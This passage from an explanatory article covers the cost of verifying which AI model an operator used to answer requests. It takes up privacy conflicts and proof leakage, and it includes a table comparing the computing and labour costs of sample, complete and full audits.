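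Full verification can also conflict with privacy promises. A checker can re-run a request only if someone has kept it. Apple promises to delete each request after responding, so nobody could later re-run one to find out which model had answered it. Keeping only fingerprints, as Beshane's prototype does, wouldn't solve this, because a checker can't recover the request from its fingerprint.

An operator can use cryptographic proofs without handing over the model, but the proofs can still leak information. Song shows that if an operator occasionally fails to produce a proof, the pattern of failures can reveal something about the model's hidden values.

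### One claim at three depths

The claim about March illustrates how these costs combine. Suppose the operator gave a million answers, each using one cent of computing, and an auditor's time costs $2,000 a day. The operator lets the auditors run the model in a secure room, and repeating an answer costs as much as producing it.

The working days in the first two rows below are guesses. The last row uses NCC Group's figure of 115 days, but examining a different service could take much more or less time.

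| Depth | Work | Computing | Labour | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Authenticate every record and re-run 299 answers | $3 | 10 days, $20,000 | With 95% confidence, under 1% of recorded answers came from another model |
| Every recorded answer | Authenticate every record and re-run all of them | $10,000 | 20 days, $40,000 | All recorded answers match the advertised model |
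| Full | Also compare the records with a complete outside record of the traffic, and examine the service's software | $10,000, plus the outside record | 115 days, $230,000 | All answers match the advertised model, if the outside record is complete |

Labour accounts for nearly all the cost of the sample, so the auditor would save little by keeping it small. Re-running 2,995 answers instead of 299 would cost $27 more and could support a claim that fewer than 0.1% of the recorded answers came from another model. The sample size would matter much more for a training run, where each repeated segment might cost thousands of dollars.

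If the operator refused to let anyone else run the model, it could supply proofs instead. At the ratio Sanjaya and colleagues measured for GPT-2, proofs for all the answers would cost about $15.6 million. This figure assumes that computing costs rise in proportion to time, and it is not a forecast for a large model. At the ratios of 71 to 93 that Song cites, the cost would be less than $1 million, but those ratios compare proving time with the time needed to process an input, not to generate an answer.

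The outside record has no price in the table because its cost depends on who the customer distrusts. A relay company that already carries the traffic might add a log cheaply. A recorder that two rival countries could both trust would be far more expensive, and its designers have so far only simulated it in software. The table also leaves out the cost of a leak. The auditors might never cause one, but a stolen copy of the weights could cost the operator more than all the other items combined.
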